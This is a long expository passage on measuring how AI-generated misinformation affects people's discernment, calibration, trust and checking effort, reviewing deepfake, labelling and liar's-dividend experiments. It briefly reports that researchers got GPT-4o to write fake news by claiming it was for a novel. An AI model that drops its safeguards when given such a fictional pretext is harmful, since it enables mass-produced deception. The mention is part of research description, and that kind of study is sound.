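*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when she says she is 70% sure. The *Brier score* combines calibration with accuracy:

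*Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²*

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25. A person who is right on 75% of headlines and says "75%" each time scores 0.1875. If she is equally accurate but says "95%" each time, her score worsens to 0.2275.

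A person who is right only 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence also scores 0.2275. The first person is overconfident, while the second has weaker discernment, so researchers need to report calibration separately. The simplest measure is average confidence minus the proportion of correct answers, which is 20 percentage points for the overconfident person and zero for the other. A fall in confidence can therefore be an improvement if people were overconfident to begin with.

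Some people have no opinion on whether a headline is true. If a test forces them to choose, many will guess, and their guesses will lower d′ as though they had misjudged the headline. If the test offers "don't know" and researchers discard those answers, the harm can disappear from the results. Suppose a third of the city's residents stop having any opinion about the headlines, while the rest still accept 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Among the remaining answers, d′ is still 1.37. Researchers therefore need to report the proportion of "don't know" answers as a separate result.

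### The Obama deepfake experiment

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed in 2020 how much researchers can learn by offering a "don't know" option. They used a well-known 2018 BuzzFeed deepfake (a synthetic video of a real person) in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump a vulgar name. The second half reveals that the actor Jordan Peele is supplying the voice. Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned 2,005 people in the UK to watch one of three versions: a four-second clip of the insult, a 26-second clip that also stopped before the reveal, or the full video. They then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

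| Version | Yes (deceived) | Don't know (uncertain) | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

The deceptive clips did not make people significantly more likely to believe that Obama had said it, but they raised the proportion who were unsure by 8 to 9 percentage points compared with the full video. Counting only "yes" answers would have missed this harm.

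People who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. The deceptive clips' estimated effect on trust through uncertainty was very small, at 0.015 points on a four-point scale, and there was no sign that the clips affected trust in any other way. The link between uncertainty and trust is only a correlation, because Vaccari and Chadwick randomised which videos people saw, not how unsure they were.

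The experiment had no group that watched an unrelated video or no video, so it is unclear whether the clips created uncertainty or the reveal removed uncertainty that people already had. The question may also have measured something other than reactions to the video. Nearly 17% of those who had just seen the fake exposed still answered "yes", perhaps because they assumed that Obama had said such a thing in private. Vaccari and Chadwick acknowledge that the word "ever" may have inflated the "don't know" answers, though they expect the effect to have been equal in all three groups.

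### Can people recognise AI-generated text, images and video?

Most recent experiments test whether people can tell AI-generated material from human-made material. People who can't may still have the facts right, since an AI-written summary of a true report is still true. Mistaking AI-generated material for human-made material is more likely to mislead people about the facts when it is a photograph or video, because people often treat these as evidence that something happened.

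In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants read short news texts and rated each one on two sliders, one for whether a machine or a person had written it and one for whether it was fake or legitimate. The study collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, on texts that included the output of six language models. Average origin ratings for all six models fell between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 (machine) to 1 (human), and ratings of machine-written and human-written texts did not differ significantly. Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell whether a machine or a person wrote a text.

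That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. About 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments split the same way, only about 46 were of human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The published figures are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people each judging at least five texts, as reported, would have made at least 5,270 judgments. The study is more useful for its design and for its finding that participants fell into "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones. In signal detection terms, the two groups seem to differ in response bias (c).

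*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) tested whether people could tell true news about South Africa from AI-written fakes. The researchers got GPT-4o to write the false stories by telling it they were for a novel. South African participants were better than others at recognising true news about their country but worse at spotting the fakes, and the researchers attributed both differences to greater trust. If they had tested only the fakes, they might have concluded that local knowledge makes people worse judges.

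For images, the results range from near-chance to very good:

- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people classify 20 images per session, drawn from a set of 120 that he had chosen to be difficult. They were right 54% of the time, and repeated attempts helped little.
- *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large web experiment in which people saw one portrait at a time, either a real photograph or the work of ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gives human results for the same two generators. People correctly identified about 85% of both real and AI portraits, although those in their sixties averaged only 66%.
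- *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested one group on everyday scenes and another on more sensitive, high-stakes ones. Both groups recognised about 80% of the real images, but they spotted only 58% of the everyday fakes and 40% of the sensitive ones.

In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants judged 18 videos each and averaged 62% correct, with individual scores from 22% to 100%. The table compares these experiments, with AI-generated items as the signal, so a positive c means participants tended to answer "real". The portrait and scene values are approximate because they were converted from the published average rates.

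| Material | Correct overall | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portraits | 85% | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| Everyday scenes | 69% | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| Sensitive scenes | 60% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Videos | 62% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Images chosen to be difficult | 54% | not reported | not reported |

The percentage of correct answers was similar for the sensitive scenes and the videos. But people viewing the sensitive scenes took most of the fakes for real, while people viewing the videos had almost no bias towards either answer. A warning that fakes are common might make people more willing to call a sensitive scene fake, but it would do little to help those judging the videos.

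People can also improve with practice. In *Bridging the Gap*, after seeing a few examples, people spotted 56% of AI images, up from 42%, and recognised 82% of real images, up from 78%. Because both figures rose, people had become better at telling the two apart, rather than just more suspicious. This corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.56 to 1.06.

These figures depend on which generators were tested and how the experiments were run. The portrait generators were leading systems in July 2025, and portraits from newer ones will be harder to spot if image quality keeps improving. The experiments also test people alone, whereas outside the laboratory they can look for the original source or ask someone else. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), whose full title includes the qualifier "For Now", studies a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious images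 together.

People who felt more confident about spotting AI portraits tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.38, so many confident people were often wrong. In the video study, overconfident people were also more willing to share what they saw. This is also a correlation, but it suggests how one person's overconfidence could affect others.

### Disputes over scoring

In many studies of news judgment, people rate headlines on a scale, for example from 1 ("unreliable") to 7 ("reliable"), instead of answering yes or no. Researchers then usually measure discernment by subtracting the average rating of false headlines from that of true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) argue in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that this difference reflects both discernment and how people use the scale.

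In one model, three groups were equally able to tell true from false, with a d′ of 1, but used a 1-to-7 rating scale differently. The first group spread its ratings across the scale, and its average rating was 0.997 points higher for true items than for false ones. This difference was 1.184 for the second group, which was more reluctant to give high ratings, and 2.180 for the third, which gave mostly 1s and 7s. A researcher relying on the difference in averages would report that the third group was more than twice as discerning as the first, although the gap came only from its preference for extreme ratings.

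Higham and colleagues recommend the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve instead. A researcher first calculates H and F counting only ratings of 7 as "true", then repeats the calculation counting both 6 and 7, and so on down the scale. Plotting H against F at each step gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) measures discernment. An AUC of 0.5 means people do no better than chance, and 1 means they discern perfectly. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen true headline seems truer than a randomly chosen false one. For the imaginary city, it would fall from about 83% before the flood to 71% in the confused population. Across the three groups in the model, AUC varied by only 0.019.

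*Bad News*, an online game meant to protect players against misinformation, appeared to improve discernment by one measure but not by another. Its developers had found that players lowered their ratings of all news after the game, but lowered those of fake news more. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data, AUC had risen only from 0.82 to 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance, while players had become clearly more inclined to reject headlines. Relying on the developers' measure could also make a flood of AI content appear to improve discernment when it had only made people more inclined to reject what they read.

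Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d, not d′), a large difference, and erred slightly towards disbelief. Pfänder and Altay used average ratings for most studies, but the main findings held when they calculated d′ and c from the raw data of 22 papers. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* similarly argues that people are quite good at telling true information from false. Even with a good formula, researchers still have to choose which headlines to test.

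Nearly all of those studies took their false headlines from fact-checking websites. Fact-checkers may choose unusually blatant claims, which would make the test easy. Three papers instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them, and had people judge them soon afterwards. In these, discernment was lower and people erred towards belief, the opposite of the bias found with fact-checked headlines. All three papers came from the US, so they don't show how people elsewhere would respond, but their headlines are closer to what people see on an ordinary day.

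Pavão's difficult images bias the results in the opposite direction from the fact-checked headlines. Researchers can make people look helpless or capable by choosing more or less convincing fakes. Measuring how often people are fooled in practice requires a sample of what they actually see.

### What happens when most of the items are false

The proportion of false items in a test can also change how people answer. Many experiments use equal numbers of true and false items. *Synthetic Realities* (2026), for instance, showed 87 participants 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. Fakes are much rarer in most people's feeds, and people may adjust to the proportion they see.

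Adjusting can be sensible. The cut-off that gives the fewest errors is:

*best c = ln(proportion false ÷ proportion true) / d′*

When half of the headlines are true and half are false, the best c is 0. The distrustful population's c of 0.43, with a d′ of 1.37, would be best if about 64% of headlines were false. Where most news is true, that much suspicion would lead people to reject too many true headlines.

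*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports evidence that people adjust to the mix of true and false headlines they see. Participants saw feeds made up mostly of true headlines or mostly of false ones. They made more and faster errors on the rarer kind, and fewer errors on the common kind, as one would expect if their cut-off for judging a headline true had moved. A researcher can therefore change a test's results by changing the mix.

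Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) ran the experiment closest to a test of volume, reported in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*. They randomly assigned 2,735 Americans to see headlines of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. Each person rated about 18 headlines, so the number of false ones ranged from about 3 to 15. Raising the proportion of false headlines did not reduce people's ability to tell true from false, but it made them more overconfident in that ability and lowered their trust in the news.

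This counts against the idea that exposure to many falsehoods quickly destroys discernment. It also seems to conflict with the deepfake experiment, in which people became less certain. But Vaccari and Chadwick measured doubt about one event, while Altay and colleagues measured confidence in one's own skill, and a person could easily be unsure about a video and still confident that they are hard to fool.

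The two studies of mixed feeds are harder to reconcile. Altay and colleagues found that the proportion of false news did not change how accurate people thought the headlines were, but a moving cut-off should have changed those ratings. An earlier version of their paper, by Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2023), reported the same two experiments under a title ending "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment", while the published title ends "Fuels Overconfidence". So the effect on judgments of individual headlines is less settled than the effect on trust.

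Neither study reproduces what happened to the resident with the tap water. Both varied the proportion of falsehoods in a general stream of headlines, while she read many conflicting accounts of a single fact. To study her kind of confusion, researchers could keep the true warning in the feed, vary the number of contradictory posts around it, and ask people how sure they were that the warning was right.

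A study would also have to test people again later. Vaccari and Chadwick could measure the effect of only one video at one moment. *Adaptive Intuitions* found that people's expectations about accuracy persisted to some extent, but people who adapt to a feed full of falsehoods in one session may adapt back when they return to their usual news. The effect could then fade within days of the experiment, whereas a permanent change in the news people see would keep renewing it.

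Gains may not last either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking with an AI system reduced people's belief in false news but did not build a lasting ability to tell true news from false. A follow-up test therefore needs new headlines as well as the original ones. If people still judge the original headlines correctly but do no better on the new ones, they have remembered some answers but have not improved at judging news.

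## Distrust: measuring when doubt spreads to true information

The distrustful population in the earlier example rejected more true headlines even though its discernment had not changed (c rose while d′ stayed the same). More suspicion can be the right response to more fakes, so researchers need to know how much doubt is warranted before they can call any of it excessive.

### What a genuine clip is worth as evidence

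Suppose a resident sees a video of her mayor telling people to boil their tap water. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the confidence she should have that the video is genuine:

*warranted confidence = (1 − s) × g / [(1 − s) × g + s × f]*

Here s is the share of fakes among clips of this kind, g is the probability that a genuine clip looks genuine to her, and f is the probability that a fake does. If she can't tell the two apart, g equals f and the formula reduces to 1 − s, so her warranted confidence in a genuine clip falls from 99% to 80% when the share of fakes rises from 1% to 20%. If she recognised half of the fakes and never mistook a genuine clip for a fake, it would still fall to 89%.

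This distrust is rational, but it also keeps true information from readers. For example, a newspaper might publish clips only when its editors are at least 95% sure they are genuine. If 1% of the clips it receives are fake, the editors can publish all of them. If 20% are fake, they have to reject any clip they can't check, and 80 of every 100 they reject are genuine.

The philosopher Don Fallis thinks the main danger of deepfakes is that they make videos less valuable as evidence. Videos then carry less information, even to viewers who are never fooled by a fake. Fallis argues in *Seeing is not believing* that people benefit from sources they can trust without much checking, because they have limited time and energy.

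The loss can be large for a single claim. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician took a bribe, and that a real bribe would have a 50% chance of appearing on video. If the chance of someone faking such a video is 0.1%, seeing one should raise her belief in the bribe to 98%. If the chance of a fake is 5%, seeing the same video should raise it only to 53%, even if the video is genuine.

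Other philosophers think the danger is smaller. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) points to the social norms that govern recordings and to the long history of doctored photographs. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) accepts that deepfakes may produce more false positives but argues that the threat to knowledge could still be negligible. The formula is compatible with both arguments because s can differ between channels. A broadcaster that would lose its reputation by airing a fake may keep its share of fakes near 1% even if 20% of clips from anonymous accounts are fake.

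*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes two ways a society can fail when fakes are widespread: people may believe convincing fabrications (credulity) or believe nothing (cynicism). Ferrara expects that societies may "rationally discount digital evidence altogether". That would go too far in the bribery example, where the video still raises the viewer's belief from 10% to 53%. A clip remains evidence as long as it is more likely to appear if the event happened than if it didn't.

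People become too distrustful when they overestimate how much content is fake. The table shows how a viewer who can't tell fake clips from genuine ones can be right or wrong about how much to trust clips in general.

| Actual share of fakes | Share she assumes | Her confidence | Warranted confidence | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 99% | None |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | None |
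| 1% | 20% | 80% | 99% | 19 points too distrustful |
| 20% | 1% | 99% | 80% | 19 points too trusting |

She is 80% sure in both the second row and the third, so a survey that recorded only her confidence could not distinguish the row where she has judged her surroundings correctly from the one where she has been misled about them.

### The liar's dividend

The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron described it in 2019. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a true story about one of four politicians, none still in office, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either made no reply or claimed that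 the story was fake. The claim either stressed how hard it has become to know what is true or blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters.

When participants had read about the scandal, both claims raised support for the politician, even among people from the opposing party. Across the four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw either claim.

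The claims mostly failed against video. Two of the experiments included video, and only one of their four comparisons showed a clear gain. That gain was 0.14 standard deviations, for the attack on opponents, in the experiment run just after the November 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the elections had sharpened party loyalties, or that people had become more familiar with deepfakes. The proportion who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. The comparison between text and video is imperfect, because the politicians called the videos deepfakes, implying that someone had fabricated them, but only had to deny the written stories.

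These experiments ended in 2022, so the resistance to claims about video may not have lasted. If viewers trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake, better video generators would weaken that trust.

Participants in the final experiment were asked directly whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Among those who saw no reply, 44% believed it, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. All the scandals were real, so the replies reduced belief in something true. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question about whether people believed "the story" and found no clear change.

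It is less certain that public worry about fakes caused the politicians' gains. In a separate experiment with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did, but by only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers note that plain denials may also work better now than they used to, but they can't tell from their data. To find out, an experiment would have to vary how many fakes people see before they hear the denial.

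### Feeds with more false news

Altay and colleagues varied the amount of false content and found that more false headlines lowered Americans' trust in the news but not their accuracy ratings of the headlines.

Participants came to distrust the news media rather than the feed, which is nearly the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies. Someone whose feed has been mostly false has good reason to doubt its next headline, but little reason to think worse of news in general, because the researchers chose the mix of true and false headlines.

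Participants in *Adaptive Intuitions* came closer to the Bayesian pattern. Their feeds contained 80% true and 20% false headlines or the reverse, according to *The news we use*, a review of the headlines that psychologists use in experiments. *Adaptive Intuitions* reports that participants' quick, intuitive responses worked like Bayesian priors, the expectations a person brings to new evidence. Someone who has adjusted to a feed of mostly false headlines would, for a while, doubt a reliable newspaper too much. Large numbers of fakes could therefore also do harm by making people doubt sources that contain none.

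Both experiments forced people to look at headlines they might otherwise have skipped. Outside the laboratory, people who already distrust the media may choose worse sources, so distrust can also lead to exposure to poor information. Altay and colleagues say they tested only the effect of the news environment on attitudes.

### Warnings and fact-checks

Efforts to protect people from misinformation can also make them distrust true information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page containing fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation or news coverage of the problem. Each type of post came in a standard version and one that the researchers had revised to avoid side effects. Everyone,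 including a control group, then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

In the US and Poland, most of the posts lowered belief in true statements, and the revised versions did no better than the standard ones. Many posts also lowered belief in false statements. In Hong Kong, no effect was statistically significant. Only fact-checks in the US clearly improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones, and standard news coverage of misinformation made Poles worse at it.

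Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many false claims people meet. In the US, fact-checks that named the politician responsible lowered the accuracy ratings of false statements by 0.35 points and those of true ones by 0.11. If errors in either direction matter equally, the average judgment improves only when:

*0.35 × share of false claims > 0.11 × share of true claims*

With the unrounded figures, false claims have to make up more than about 23% of what people see for the intervention to do more good than harm. For standard news coverage of misinformation, the threshold is 47%. *The news we use* cites an estimate that fake news may be less than 1% of the news people consume. On that estimate, both would do more harm than good. But the two kinds of error may not matter equally, since a false belief about a medicine can be far more dangerous than unnecessary doubt about a minor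 news story.

The effects were also brief, and had all disappeared when Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later. A single warning is therefore unlikely to do lasting damage, though nobody in this experiment saw warnings every day, as a regular news reader might. A later *Author Correction* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) added funding by Facebook's owner, Meta, to the declaration of competing interests.

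*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, raises the possibility that such scepticism is an artefact of study design, such as the balance between true and false items. That balance does not explain the result of Hoes and colleagues' experiment well, because most of its test statements were true.

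### "AI-generated" labels on true headlines

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow reported in 2022 that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that real videos were fake. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) looked for a similar side effect of labels in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Half of the headlines were true and half were false. For each story, participants saw a version written by either a person or ChatGPT.

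An "AI-generated" label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, by 2.66 percentage points on average in the first experiment. A "false" label on false headlines lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label reduced belief in both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. Without labels, people rated the AI versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

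In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants what the label meant. The label had no detectable effect when participants were told that AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft. When they were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the effect was about the same as with no explanation. People therefore seem to assume full automation unless told otherwise. Altay and Gilardi also cite work by Toff and Simon, in which listing the sources behind an AI-written article greatly reduced readers' distrust of it.

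The doubt was unwarranted in these experiments because labelled headlines were false no more often than unlabelled ones. Outside the experiments, the label might predict errors. If sites that publish fully automated articles make more mistakes than newsrooms do, readers would be reasonable to believe labelled headlines slightly less.

The labels did not lower belief in the unlabelled headlines beside them or reduce trust in the news. This is fairly good evidence against the fear that a few labels will make people doubt everything. But participants saw at most eight labels among sixteen headlines, in a survey of about six minutes, so the experiments don't show what happens when people see labels in their feeds for months.

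### Suspicion of genuine photographs and videos

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, some users test others by posting an image or video that they already know is genuine or AI-generated. They send the answer privately to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours along with a score for how strongly the comments leaned towards "AI". *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* analyses 285 posts from May 2025 to April 2026 that had both a score and a verified answer.

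The community judged 55 of 166 genuine items (33%) to be AI-generated and 24 of 119 AI-generated items (20%) to be real. The odds of misjudging a genuine item rose by about 16% a month. Judgments of AI-generated items seemed to improve at a similar rate, although that trend fell just short of statistical significance. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, so the community seems to have become more suspicious rather than less skilled.

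If the score is treated as a probability, as it is in the study, the community gave the average post a 53% chance of being AI-generated. The actual proportion was 42%, so the community was about 11 percentage points too suspicious. But people probably post genuine items because they look odd, and the rise in errors could mean that posters found odder pictures as the year went on.

The same error rates would make a larger share of accusations false where fakes are rarer. On the forum, 37% of the items that the community judged to be AI-generated were genuine. In a feed where only 10% of items were AI-generated, that share would be 79%.

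Few disputes outside the forum have a verified answer. *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026) describes an analysis that attributed 60% of a bestselling novel to AI, and notes that the detection tools are controversial because of false positives. Without independent evidence of who wrote a book, nobody can tell whether such an accusation is false. A rise in accusations could therefore mean more undisclosed AI use, more suspicion or both.

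### What survey questions about trust measure

Surveys usually ask about trust in general terms. Schiff and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with "I trust the media" and "I believe that the media reports the news fairly". Altay and Gilardi asked about trust in "most news most of the time", in journalists and in news on social media. Hoes and colleagues averaged trust in seven institutions, including journalists, scientists and the government.

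Answers to questions about trust in the media are a poor guide to whether someone will believe a particular report. In Schiff and colleagues' final experiment, only 23% of people who saw no reply from the politician said they trusted the media, but 44% believed the report. People asked about "the media" may think of a television channel they dislike, whereas they can judge a report by its details and plausibility. In the experiments in this section, general trust and belief in true items often did not change together.

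| Study | What the researchers varied | Belief in true items | General trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altay and colleagues | Proportion of false headlines | No clear change | Fell |
| Schiff and colleagues (text) | Claim that a true story is fake | Fell when the question was specific | No clear change |
| Hoes and colleagues | Fact-checks, tips and news coverage | Fell in the US and Poland | Mostly unchanged |
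| Altay and Gilardi | "AI-generated" labels | Fell for labelled headlines only | No clear change |

A researcher who asked only about trust would have found the harm in the first row but missed most of it in the last three. People's behaviour can also differ from their stated trust. In one field experiment with a newspaper, trust in the news fell while readership rose.

Averages across types of media can also hide opposite changes. *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* reports that people who read about misinformation trusted news on social media less but print news more. A question about trust in "the news" might have shown no change, even though readers had shifted their trust towards print, which could be an improvement.

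These problems make it hard to blame AI for a long-run decline in trust. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, which were run before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, already only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no denial trusted the media. The figure also differed by 5 points between two samples recruited a few months apart through the same survey company, so small changes from year to year may mean little. *Misinformation in action*, which combined repeated surveys with records of online activity, linked exposure to fake news with lower trust in mainstream media across party lines, also before generative AI. Pfänder and Altay also point to populist leaders' attacks on the press. National trends can't separate AI's effect from these other causes, because there is no control group that lived through the same years without AI.

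### When more scepticism is healthy

More doubt could be an improvement if people start out too trusting. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* reviews research on lying, which finds that people tend to believe what others tell them. When researchers make participants suspicious, the participants catch more false messages but recognise fewer true ones. Altay and Gilardi accept that scepticism can be useful where much of the information is poor.

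In Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, people leaned towards disbelief when fact-checkers had chosen the false headlines, which suggests that many people's doubt has already spread to true news. People were clearly too sceptical of headlines that went against their politics, but showed no such bias against headlines that agreed with their politics. Healthy scepticism would depend instead on the quality of the evidence.

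To decide between the two views, researchers must compare how strongly people believe true items with how strongly they should believe them given the actual rate of fakes. They would need a representative sample of what people see, independent verification of each item, and each person's estimate of the probability that it is true. From the share of false items and people's ability to tell true items from false ones, they could then calculate how strongly an ideal reasoner with the same ability would believe the true ones.

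In a hypothetical city, residents have a d′ of 1.37 and 1% of headlines are false. An ideal reasoner with the same d′ would give true headlines an average probability of about 99%. If the share of false headlines rose to 20%, that average would fall to about 85%. If the residents' own average fell from 99% to 70%, 14 points of the fall would be warranted and the other 15 would be excessive. If it fell only to 85%, those who call the new scepticism healthy would be right that residents had responded sensibly, but the city would still have lost evidence it could once rely on.

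Researchers should also do the calculation separately for welcome and unwelcome news, because someone who believes everything from her own side and nothing from the other may look well calibrated on average.

The two parts of the fall need different remedies. Only fewer fakes, or better ways to prove that an item is genuine, can restore the 14 points. The 15 points come from a mistaken idea of how common fakes are, which accurate information might correct. Hoes and colleagues tried something similar with revised news coverage that told people misinformation is not widespread, but belief in true statements still fell. They suggest that giving people an actual number might work better.

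## Exhausted readers: measuring the cost of checking and the decision to stop

A reader who knows exactly how common fakes are still has to check whether a particular item is fake. Checking takes attention, which is scarce when information is plentiful. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared the problem to his neighbours' rabbits, since more rabbits meant less lettuce for each. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, reproduces a passage in which Simon adds that people must then divide their attention efficiently among too many sources.

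### A rule for deciding when to check

*Checking cost* is the time and effort needed to establish whether an item is reliable. A reader can rely on an item, ignore it, or check it first. Checking is worthwhile when:

*value of knowing > checking cost*

The value of knowing is how much better off she expects to be than if she made her best choice without checking. Suppose that relying on a reliable item gains her b, relying on an unreliable one costs her h, and ignoring an item gains her nothing. Suppose also that a check always gives the right answer. If p is the share of items that are reliable, then:

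*value of knowing = the smaller of p × b and (1 − p) × h*

Here p × b is the average benefit she would miss by ignoring everything, and (1 − p) × h is the average loss from relying on everything. Without checking, she would choose the option with the smaller of these two amounts, so she gains that amount by checking.

Everything in the table is in minutes of her time, assuming that b and h are both 20 and a check takes 3.

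| Share of items that are reliable | Rely without checking | Check first | Ignore | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 18 | 16 | 0 | Rely |
| 60% | 4 | 9 | 0 | Check |
| 10% | −16 | −1 | 0 | Ignore |

As low-quality items multiply, a sensible reader starts checking and later stops. In the bottom row, she would spend 30 minutes on checks for every reliable item she found, and that item would be worth only 20 minutes of her time. Researchers who ran an experiment with a moderate amount of bad content could therefore conclude that it makes people more careful, even though a larger amount would make them give up.

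Harder checks can also make a reader stop checking, and what she does next depends on p, the share of items that are reliable. If better fakes raise the time each check takes from 3 minutes to 9, her best choice is to rely on everything when 60% of items are reliable, even though 40% are not, and to ignore everything when only 40% are reliable.

She could also switch to a famous newspaper. If 95% of its items are reliable, each is worth 18 minutes to her without checking, twice what she gets by checking an item from a feed that is 60% reliable. This is reasonable for her, but it means a new local website also loses her as a reader, even if its reports are accurate. And if no famous source covers her town's water supply, she may stop following the subject.

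Real readers don't know p, and they tire, so checking takes them more effort as the day goes on. The rule also leaves out the benefit to other people. Someone who checks a false post and decides not to share it protects her friends as well as herself, so readers may stop checking sooner than would be best for everyone.

Some evidence suggests that people check more when knowing the answer is worth more to them. Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Motivation Gap* that incentives improved both discernment and verification of "cheapfakes", which are real images presented misleadingly. People who don't check may therefore lack a reason to do so rather than the skill. An experiment that rewards correct answers could also overstate how much people check at home.

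### What the measures miss

Researchers can look for exhausted readers in at least six ways, none of which is enough alone.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per item | How much effort readers make | Whether they are checking or just reading slowly |
| Share of items checked | How often readers look further | Whether unchecked items reflect trust or giving up |
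| Accuracy late in a session compared with early | Whether judgment worsens within a sitting | People who leave early, and effects that last for months |
| Self-reported overload | How hard people find the task | Whether their judgment is any worse |
| News avoidance | How many people turn away | Why they do so, and what they read instead |
| Knowledge of current events | What people end up knowing | Whether volume, poor reporting or lack of interest is to blame |

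The share of items checked can also fall when nobody's behaviour has changed. A reader who spends 30 minutes a day on three-minute checks can check ten items. If her feed grows from 20 items a day to 200, the share she checks falls from 50% to 5%. Researchers should therefore report the number of checks as well as the share.

### Accuracy in a long session

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, collected 2,438 judgments of short news texts from 504 people. Accuracy at telling fake news from real news fell from 71.2% on the first ten texts to 60.9% on texts 21 to 30, while accuracy at telling machine-written from human-written text stayed at about 56%. Loth and colleagues suggest that judging content may take more mental effort than judging who wrote it, so high-volume campaigns might exhaust readers. They call the trend exploratory and say they did not test such campaigns.

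The drop may have occurred entirely because more accurate participants stopped earlier, rather than because people tired. Participants averaged fewer than five judgments each. If everyone judged at least one text, at most 96 people can have reached a 21st text. For example, suppose 100 people who are right 73% of the time and 20 who are right 61% of the time judge the early texts. Their combined accuracy is 71%. If the 100 then leave, accuracy falls to 61% even though nobody has become less accurate.

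Loth and colleagues did not adjust for people dropping out. A better experiment would randomly assign people to judge the same test items either at the start or after thirty others, and would pay everyone to finish. It should also report d′ (skill) and c (bias) separately, to show whether tiredness affects skill or only bias.

The median time per text was 34 seconds, enough to form an impression but hardly enough to look up a source. Judgments slower than the median were right about whether the news was fake 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for quicker ones. The paper suggests that platforms could add prompts or short compulsory delays. But careful people may simply be slower, in which case delaying a careless reader would achieve little. A delay would also make every reliable item take longer to read.

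### Self-reported overload and news avoidance

*Signal, Noise, and Burnout* (Lee, 2025) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 9,360 US adults, conducted in September 2024 during the presidential campaign. People who relied on social media and people who relied on mainstream news did not differ significantly in how much difficulty they reported in telling what was true. Lee had expected social media users to report more difficulty, because no editor had checked the posts for them. Reported difficulty was instead associated with age, education and fatigue with the news.

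If generated content had already been exhausting social media users, they would probably have reported more difficulty judging news than other people did. They didn't, but this is weak evidence against the idea, because someone who never tries to check a post has little difficulty to report. The link with fatigue is also hard to interpret, because a single survey can't show whether hard-to-judge news tires people or tired people find any news hard to judge.

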